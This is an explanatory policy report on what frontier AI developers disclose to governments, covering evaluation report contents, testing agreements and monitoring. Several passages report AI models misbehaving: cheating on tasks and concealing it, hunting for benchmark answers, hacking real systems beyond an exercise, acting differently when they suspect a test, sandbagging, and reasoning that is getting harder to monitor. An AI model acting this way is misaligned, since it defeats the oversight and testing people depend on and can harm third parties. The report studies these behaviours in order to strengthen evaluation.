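# Sharing frontier AI evaluation results with governments: what developers would have to disclose, what oversight it allows, and the risks

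## What developers know about their models and what governments ask to see

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them before release, and governments increasingly ask to see the results. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers share most of these results by agreement, while the European Union, California and New York legally require some reporting. The material ranges from exam-style scores to research findings that bear on national security. Governments can get it from written results, direct use of the model, incident reports or publications. These sources are easy to confuse, but officials learn very different things from each.

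*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced systems. This definition moves with the field, so a model that qualified in 2024 would not qualify now. Legislators want something they can measure, so laws usually rely on the amount of computation used in training ("compute") and on the developer's revenue. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "frontier" for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. That is closer to why governments care, but nobody can apply it without first testing the model.

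An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs, stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The simplest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre, has 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that their answers could serve a good or a harmful purpose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They also usually answered questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use, so the test gave results on both ability and safeguards. Scale does not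 publish the questions, because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without being more capable.

### What a developer holds before release

A chemistry score is a small part of what a developer may know by launch day. Capability tests also include long practical tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Results on these tasks depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Red teams, who attack the model as a hostile user would, record the tricks that worked. Safeguard tests measure how often refusals and filters stop such tricks. Developers also study how the model behaves, such as whether it deceives users or acts differently when its input looks like a test. Staff often use a model inside the company before its public release, and the developer's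 records of this internal deployment may include mishaps that no planned test would have produced.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, sort this kind of material by who should receive it. Details of architecture, compute, training data and upcoming training runs would go only to governments because they are commercially sensitive. Test results, incidents, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions counts as both a capability and a safety measure, and they leave open whether rival developers should see it.

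Security research fits poorly into any such scheme. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. In December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. This time the companies told the US government first, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and named no algorithms. A weakness in a cipher affects everyone who relies on the cipher, whatever happens to the model, whereas an ordinary test score describes one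 model and matters less if the developer never releases it.

### Results, access, incidents and publication

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a company's computer network. Its engineers build an imitation network on isolated machines and give the model ordinary hacking tools. The model breaks in on seven of twenty attempts.

If the developer sends the government this *result*, officials learn the score and, from a good report, how the engineers set up the test and how much help the model had. They learn nothing about tests the developer did not run, and they cannot tell from a score of seven out of twenty whether better prompting or more time would have produced fifteen. They depend on the developer to choose the test well and report on it honestly.

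Access to the model itself removes some of that dependence. Government staff can test the model on networks they design, including ones modelled on secret systems that the developer could never see. They can also test it with fewer or no safeguards, which matters because a model that refuses to attack a network scores zero, however skilled it is. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the US testing centre.) By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. But the government's testers do not see the company's internal deployment logs, training data or earlier results unless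 the developer provides them.

Now suppose that on the twelfth attempt the model escapes the isolated machines and enters a real firm's server. That is an *incident*, and a report on it would cover what the model did, which systems it reached, what damage followed and how quickly the developer noticed. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner. Capability scores don't include facts like that, but incident reports come only after the event. If all twenty attempts had stayed inside the imitation network, officials would have learned nothing from an incident-reporting rule, even if the model had succeeded every time.

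*Publication* makes a version of the findings available to everyone. For example, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced before the broad release of its Astra model that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that its most powerful cyber capabilities would at first go only to trusted testers. Readers of such a notice learn the conclusion and perhaps the score, but they should not learn the working steps of an attack, because criminals can read it too. The published version is less detailed, but critics who have no contract with the developer or the government can examine it.

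Governments also publish evaluations, and NIST lists some of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai among the US centre's output. Those companies had released the models' weights, the numerical parameters a model runs on, so anyone with enough computing power could test them without an agreement. The question of what a developer must hand over arises mainly for models it keeps on its own servers and for any model before release.

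### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

The first promises already mixed these forms of sharing. In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release, with outside experts taking part, and to share information on managing AI risks with governments and one another. They also promised to publicly report their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use", as quoted by Kolt and colleagues. None of these commitments required a company to hand over a model or the full results of any particular test.

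Britain focused on access that year. Some developers promised to give the UK government "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. The government also asked leading companies about their safety practices and published the details.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and what it would do as a model approached that level. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. In those cases they would share the details with trusted actors, including their home governments. Most later arrangements also have developers share with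 governments the findings that are too sensitive to publish.

Neither set of commitments specified what a report to a government had to contain or carried a penalty. The United States has continued to rely on voluntary promises. An executive order by President Biden briefly required companies to report, but President Trump repealed that requirement. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for a new safety pact based on what he called "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

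### Who receives the information

The main American recipient is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), MeriTalk reported. The current name appears to follow from an order of September 29, 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October 28, FedScoop was describing the centre as "recently renamed". Its testing agreements and most of its published evaluations carry the earlier names.

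The centre's work has changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre works through voluntary agreements. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, created another route for models with strong cyber capabilities. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

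That counterpart, UK AISI, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Since July 2026 it has belonged to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It is a research organisation with no regulatory powers, and it tests models before release under agreements with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the office, as Schuett and colleagues note.

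The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It belongs to TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. In a notice on December 2, 2026, the NSA called for an immediate move to newer encryption standards and referred to the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI had reported.

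Two US states have their own agencies to receive information from AI developers. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents, which state law defines as certain serious failures and harms. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers, under a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Kolt and colleagues argue that a government recipient needs the security to protect what it receives, the technical skill to understand it, the authority and resources to act on it, and independence. They doubt that one body should receive everything and suggest that cyber findings might go to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. Among existing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI have expert testers but cannot order a developer to change a model, whereas the EU AI Office has legal powers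 over developers.

### The case for sharing and the case against

The basic argument for sharing is that governments cannot prepare for risks they don't know about. In the network example, officials who hear of the result before release, rather than from the newspapers, have time to warn hospitals and banks or to ask for further tests. Kolt and colleagues make the same point about lawmaking. They note that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not cover the general-purpose models that soon became its hardest subject, and they take this omission as a sign of how little regulators knew. They add that aviation authorities inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products. Schuett and colleagues also argue that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. A government that waits for companies to volunteer bad news may therefore wait too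 long. Reporting might also change how developers behave, since a company that expects to show its results has more reason to test properly before release.

All of this depends on governments being able to use what they learn. Kolt and colleagues concede that governments still have to build up both the skills and the authority to do so.

Objections to sharing results with governments concern staff time, leaks and the state itself. Writing reports takes time from the people who test and fix the model, usually in the weeks before a launch. Detailed requirements can also produce what Schuett and colleagues call a "box-ticking attitude". Each extra copy of a sensitive finding increases the chance that a thief will steal it or a careless official will release it, and the finding may be a trade secret, a method of attack, or both.

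The state may also misuse what it receives. An intelligence service could use a reported flaw to break into systems rather than help repair them, and the NSA does both kinds of work. Officials could use a bad result to punish a company they dislike, or suppress one that embarrasses a company they favour. Some of the distrust comes from inside government. When Lutnick renamed the US institute in 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

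These objections apply more strongly to some forms of sharing than to others. A government that has only the score from the network test has little that a thief could use or an official could turn into a weapon. The model with its safeguards removed, or the attack that worked, is worth stealing, but it also gives the government a far better basis for judging the danger.

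## What an evaluation report must contain to be useful

A bare score is of little use to a thief, but officials can't do much with it either. Suppose the company that tested its model on an imitation network tells the government only that the model failed. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused the task, run out of time or had a tool that crashed on every attempt, or the engineers may have tried only once, with a poor prompt. An official should be reassured only if the model lacks the skill, and can't tell from this report whether it does.

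An evaluation report needs to describe the test conditions because they affect what the result means. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. The rate of about one in five is therefore for a model told to hack, with internet access and without those safeguards, and may not apply to ordinary use. UK AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default, so a lower rate in a later test could reflect the new set-up rather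 than an improvement in the model's behaviour.

### The parts of a usable report

A report has to identify the exact version of the model. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, and late training can add skills or change what the model refuses. If the government receives results for an early version, it needs to know how the released one differs. Results also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because people find better prompts and build better tools around it. Microsoft promises in its safety policy to run new tests at least every six months for this reason.

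Elicitation gives a developer the most room to make a result look reassuring, whether or not it means to. A useful report lists the prompts, extra training, time and computing budget that testers used, and compares them with what an attacker could plausibly use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard when scoring company policies, which is that testers should try as hard as the people who might misuse the model.

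The report should give the number of attempts alongside this result. "Seven out of twenty" could mean twenty attempts at one network, one attempt at each of twenty networks, or the best of ten attempts at each of twenty networks. A model that succeeds on seven networks with ten attempts at each is much weaker than one that succeeds on seven with a single attempt at each. The report should also list the software the model could use and state whether a person stepped in when it got stuck.

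Officials need results with safeguards off to know what the model can do, and so what a thief could do with it, and results with safeguards on to know what a hostile customer could get from it. Safeguard results are more informative when they report how much effort a bypass took, not just whether one was found. According to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time UK AISI's red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The institute could still bypass every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail report would have recorded the same failure for both generations.

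The report should also compare the model's scores with human scores. The best model in Scale AI's chemistry test answered about 67% of the questions correctly, which would be alarming if trained chemists scored 40% but much less so if they scored 95%. The report should say who the humans were, how long they had and whether they could look things up. Comparisons with experts and with novices serve different purposes, because a model that falls short of an expert may still help a novice do something dangerous.

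Officials cannot check any of this without the transcripts, the full records of what the model read, wrote and did in each run. Transcripts matter partly because models cheat, UK AISI's term for completing a task by exploiting the task or its environment instead of solving it. Every model UK AISI tested for this behaviour attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, recounts that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 searched for the answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, and tried to decrypt the evaluation data. A model that does this can earn a high score for a skill it has not shown. Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too low, for example because a run was counted as a failure when a server went down one step before the end. However, transcripts of a successful attack contain the attack, so an official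 might read them on the developer's premises, or read a sample chosen by the official rather than the developer.

A report should then set out what the developer plans to do about the result. A promise to add a filter gives little assurance until someone has tested the filter against the attacks that worked. The report should also state when the mitigation will be in place, since a filter added a month after release leaves customers using the model without that protection for a month.

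Finally, the report must state what the developer did not test, which is the easiest part to leave out. A developer may have skipped an area of risk, tested only in English, or dropped a test that proved too expensive. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of twelve companies' policies cover only two to four areas of risk and that most do not explain the choice. If a report has no chemistry results, an official should be able to tell whether the model did badly at chemistry, the developer never tested it, or the developer tested it and withheld the result.

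### What "the model failed" means in numbers

A usable report also states how uncertain its results are. If a model succeeds in seven of twenty attempts, the observed rate is 35%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. Results are also uncertain when the model never succeeds, though this is less obvious.

Let *p* be the model's true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

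*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For 20 attempts it is 13.9%. So if an official reads that the model failed and learns that the developer tried twenty times, the evidence does not rule out a model that breaks in about once in every seven attempts. For 300 attempts the bound falls to about 1%. The phrase "the model failed" would be equally true in both reports, although the second provides far stronger evidence. (For large *n* the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*, which is easy to work out while reading.)

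If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, evaluators may report that as a failure. But an attacker who can try 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once.

A model with a 5% success rate has about a 36% chance of failing all twenty attempts in a test. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the model never succeeded and release it, even though an attacker with fifty tries would very probably succeed. Even after 300 failures, a true success rate at the 1% upper bound would give the same attacker about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

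Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is only approximately true in practice. If the model fails because it lacks one piece of knowledge, its fiftieth attempt will probably fail like its first, and the 92% is too high. The bound on the success rate also covers only the set-up that the developer tested. Three hundred attempts with a bad prompt are little evidence of how the model would perform with a better one. It also matters how easily an attacker can retry. Someone attacking a live company network may trigger an alarm on the second attempt, whereas someone searching for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can keep trying and check each result in private. Developers should state in the report which of these situations the test resembles.

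A version of the one-line report that an official could use might read: "The final pre-release version of the model broke into the network on none of 20 attempts, with safeguards off, a standard set of hacking tools and four hours per attempt. Its success rate in these conditions is below 13.9%, with 95% confidence. Two professional testers broke in within six hours. On three attempts, the model was still making progress when time ran out. The developer did not try extra training or a longer time limit." An official would know from the last two sentences which test to ask for next.

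### What researchers have asked developers to report

The main proposals for what a report should contain cover more than single tests. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues not only sorted material by recipient but also requested several kinds of information that would help with the problems above. They want safety evaluations from before and after release, together with the underlying code and data, so that an official could see the exact prompts and, given access to the model, rerun the test. They also ask for near misses, meaning harms that almost happened, and for cases where a company's safety procedures failed or its staff did not follow them. They note that public databases of AI incidents mostly leave out near misses. Finally, they ask for statistics on how customers use a model and what the developer expects them to use it for, since a capability matters more to a government once millions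 of people rely on it.

Developers now use their models inside the company to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model, so the model on sale may not be the one that matters most. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ask what governments and the public should know about this use, partly because existing laws require reports on it without listing what they must contain. Many researchers define an internally deployed model as one available only inside the company, but Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work there, even if customers can also buy it. Their definition seems better for reporting, because a model that writes the training code for its successor can do the same damage whether or not it is on sale.

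Their list of disclosures has four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Many of the items are questions with short factual answers:

- What share of the computing power that the company spends on running models internally goes to these models?
- Do they usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review?
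- How has the company tried to break its own safeguards, and how do the models score on tests of whether they notice an evaluation?
- Which uses does the company forbid, and roughly how many employees have access?

An official who receives such answers every few months could notice that models have gone from working alone for minutes to working alone for days, a change that no capability score would show directly.

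Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing the share of computing power used for internal work could expose a company's strategy, and that rivals who learn of a sharp rise might speed up their own research. They also note that hard benchmarks of AI research skill are expensive to run reliably, and that the best models may soon score too close to the maximum for the results to mean much. They propose that companies publish summaries, give the detail to regulators or trusted outsiders through secure channels, and report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They admit that redaction cannot protect a company from a regulator who understands the report and dislikes what is in it. Governments want the reports so that regulators can make such judgments, but this gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

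They also report that a researcher at METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. This supports outside scrutiny, but it is better evidence for giving evaluators access to systems than for written reports. Even a complete description of the same systems might not have revealed weaknesses that Anthropic had missed.

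Neither list specifies when a developer should share its results. Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that developers inform governments too late. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 14, 2024, but did not publish its system card, the document describing the model's tests and risks, until August 8. None of the voluntary codes they reviewed that year, including the White House commitments, required companies to share information about dangerous capabilities before release.

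The scheme starts from a "red line", a capability that would pose an unacceptable risk without adequate safeguards. Developers would agree on its precursors, the lesser abilities a model is likely to show first, and group them into zones by how close they are to the line. When internal tests first reveal a precursor, the developer tells an AI safety institute at once instead of waiting for the launch. As models move through the zones, the institute protects the information more strictly and classifies it if necessary. Institutes in different countries share what they learn to the extent that the recipient can keep it secure. In the network example, the red line might be an unaided break-in at a well-defended company. Precursors might include finding a known flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving from one machine to another. An institute told as soon as a model can write the exploit code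 would have months to prepare for models that can move between machines.

Early notices triggered by precursor abilities depend on dangerous abilities appearing in a predictable order. If a model gains several at once, or if better elicitation reveals skills it already had, the early notices may arrive at the same time as the one they were meant to precede. Developers would also have to agree on the precursors, although each has a commercial reason to present its own models as far from the danger threshold. An imperfect warning before release still gives officials more options than a complete report three months after it.

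### What companies have promised

Developers' own safety frameworks are much less specific than these proposals. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They rated each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked for consistency. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

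One criterion is whether the company shares information with industry peers and government bodies. The median is 25%, but the spread is very wide. The table lists this criterion beside another, which is whether the company justifies its elicitation as comparable to what attackers would do.

| Company | Sharing with peers and governments | Justifying elicitation effort | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
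| Anthropic | 90% | 75% | 34% |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 24% |
| Amazon | 75% | 25% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 25% | 50% | 21% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 90% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 75% | 18% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 11% |

OpenAI has the best score for elicitation and one of the worst for sharing. Its framework describes careful testing and mentions working with governments, but does not specify what OpenAI would tell them. Google DeepMind lists the information it would share, but identifies the recipients only as "appropriate government authorities". Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level, and to share worrying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities with bodies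 such as AI safety institutes. G42, an Emirati company, promised to give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detail than it publishes.

Even a score of 90% therefore means only that a company has clearly promised to tell someone something. Officials would learn from Anthropic's notice that a model had passed a threshold, but the notice alone would not show how many attempts the testers made or what they left out. It would also come later than the warnings Pistillo and Stix want. No company scored above zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

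These scores need careful reading, because the sharing criterion makes up only about 0.4% of the overall figure, which therefore barely measures government reporting. That criterion also covers sharing with rival companies, so a firm can earn credit for exchanging threat information with competitors. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They also scored only companies' documents, which can differ from their conduct. OpenAI scored only 10%, yet Charnock and colleagues report that it and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of their safeguards to attack, and that both companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards. A score can also overstate what a company does. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model's tests.

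Developers also change their promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework without explaining the change, and lost marks on sharing with outside bodies. Anthropic's 90% applies to its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that Stelling and colleagues did not score. Officials can't rely on a framework to tell them what a developer will report next year, because the developer is free to rewrite it.

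### When the model suspects a test

A report could contain everything described so far and still mislead, because the model may behave differently in a test. UK AISI's findings of December 2026 support this concern. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

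Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it measures something narrower. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity, and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema fairly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A model that notices every test and behaves the same anyway is less of a problem for an official than one that notices a tenth of them and behaves well only in those.

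Evaluators sometimes conclude that their tests reveal little about a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that early versions of Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A report that included this finding would be more useful to a government than a reassuring score from the same tests.

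Developers can also use test-awareness to excuse a bad result, by arguing that a model which believes its victims are imaginary has shown nothing about how it treats real ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created UK AISI's hacking exercise in simulation, and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model wrote about simulation. Their advice seems right for reports to governments, since developers could otherwise discount most of their bad results by saying the model had noticed the test.

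### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Much of what testers know about these problems comes from a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before it answers or acts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes this point about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Testers cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model is weak or sandbagging, but they sometimes can from its written reasoning. This is a large part of the case for giving officials transcripts.

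AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that transcripts are becoming weaker evidence of how a model reasons. AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems a model could solve without writing down any working, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. 凤凰网科技 reported that the previous best was about 6 minutes. If a model can do this much reasoning without writing it down, a reader of its transcript may see the answer but little of how the model reached it. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

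Developers have reported similar findings. Google DeepMind has called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", although it still found the reasoning legible and informative. OpenAI reported a marked decline for Astra. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the UK institute's findings, that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

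The 40- and 6-minute figures are estimates for mathematics, and a model may need to write down more when it plans a long attack on a network. The test of whether models can leave things out used explicit instructions, so it does not show how often they omit things unprompted. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

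A statement such as "we found no sign of deception in the transcripts" was stronger evidence when models had to write down most of their thinking. A developer reporting to a government should therefore state which of its conclusions rest on reading the model's reasoning, and how much the model can do without writing its reasoning down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers should disclose the same small set of indicators for successive models. Outside evaluators could then track the decline in monitorability from one model to the next, and developers would have a stronger reason to slow it.

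## Voluntary testing agreements and early government access

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a developer to hand over a model. If an official reads that a model failed twenty times to break into a network and wants to know what would happen in three hundred attempts, the government can run them only if the company agrees. In the United States, a company can agree either by signing a testing agreement with CAISI or, since June 2026, by offering the government a model with strong hacking skills under Executive Order 14409, which gives the NSA the leading role.

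### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, each with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They had no provision for informing the public about the tests and did not cover other companies building frontier models.

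The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. NIST said in May 2026 that the new versions reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions to CAISI and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson called them "updated MOUs" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually records what two parties intend to do without letting either sue if the other does not do it. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. NIST did not mention Meta in the announcement.

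Some time before launching a new model, a company gives CAISI access to it, often without its usual safeguards. CAISI's staff run the tests, in a classified environment if necessary. Specialists from other agencies can take part and send comments through the TRAINS taskforce. CAISI can also test the model again after launch.

If CAISI builds a test from classified material, the developer's engineers may be unable to see why their model did well or badly unless they hold security clearances. A developer told only that its model "passed" a classified hacking test lacks the details needed to interpret the result, as does an official told only that a model "failed" one.

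In return for access, the company gets findings from testers who may know things about foreign hacking groups that it does not. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of sharing information, so the company decides what to do about a flaw. Another aim is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The results therefore also help officials compare American models with Chinese ones, which has little to do with whether a particular model is safe to release.

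NIST's announcement omits most of what a company's lawyer would ask about first. It does not specify how long CAISI keeps transcripts, who may handle them, how either side can end the agreement, or what then happens to material the government already holds. It also does not specify whether the testers receive a copy of the model or use it on the company's servers. This matters a great deal for a version without safeguards, because a thief who broke into the centre could steal a copy, whereas the company can cut off access to its own servers at any time. The agreements themselves may settle these points, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether they do.

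### What the testing has found

In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025), NIST reports that CAISI, working with UK AISI, helped the two companies find security problems in their most advanced systems. Both companies made what NIST calls "concrete security improvements" as a result and described them in blog posts. NIST does not name the flaws or explain how the testers found them. Its account fits the safeguard tests that Charnock and colleagues describe.

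This is good evidence that government testers can find weaknesses a developer has missed, and that the developer will fix them. But when a tester finds a way around a safeguard, the government and the developer want the same thing, because the developer can fix the safeguard and launch roughly as planned. They would be more likely to disagree if testers found that the model itself was too dangerous to launch, and NIST describes no such case.

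NIST's May 2026 count of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because it combines tests before and after release without giving separate figures. NIST also does not say how many evaluations found a serious problem or led a company to change anything. An afternoon of benchmark testing and a month of red-team attacks could each count as one evaluation. Later reports might have filled in some of these gaps, but by November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

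### Britain's arrangements

UK AISI works in much the same way. It too can receive a model without the usual cyber safeguards, as the exercise with Mythos 5 showed. Unlike CAISI, it has continued to publish findings about particular models. But the developers it depends on most are American, so the US government can interrupt its work without consulting Britain.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could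 withhold new AI models*, 2026). An unnamed senior official defended it, saying that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days before the request became public, so British testers could presumably have used them as ordinary customers by then. But they would have missed the chance to test the models before release, when a developer can still change them easily, and would not have had access to any version with its safeguards removed.

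*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its decision. UK AISI's December findings include pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, so at least Anthropic appears to have resumed sharing.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government and private computer systems. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a scheme for early access to models. These agencies include the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role.

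Section 3(a) provides for a classified benchmarking process that measures how well AI models can hack. The agencies use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

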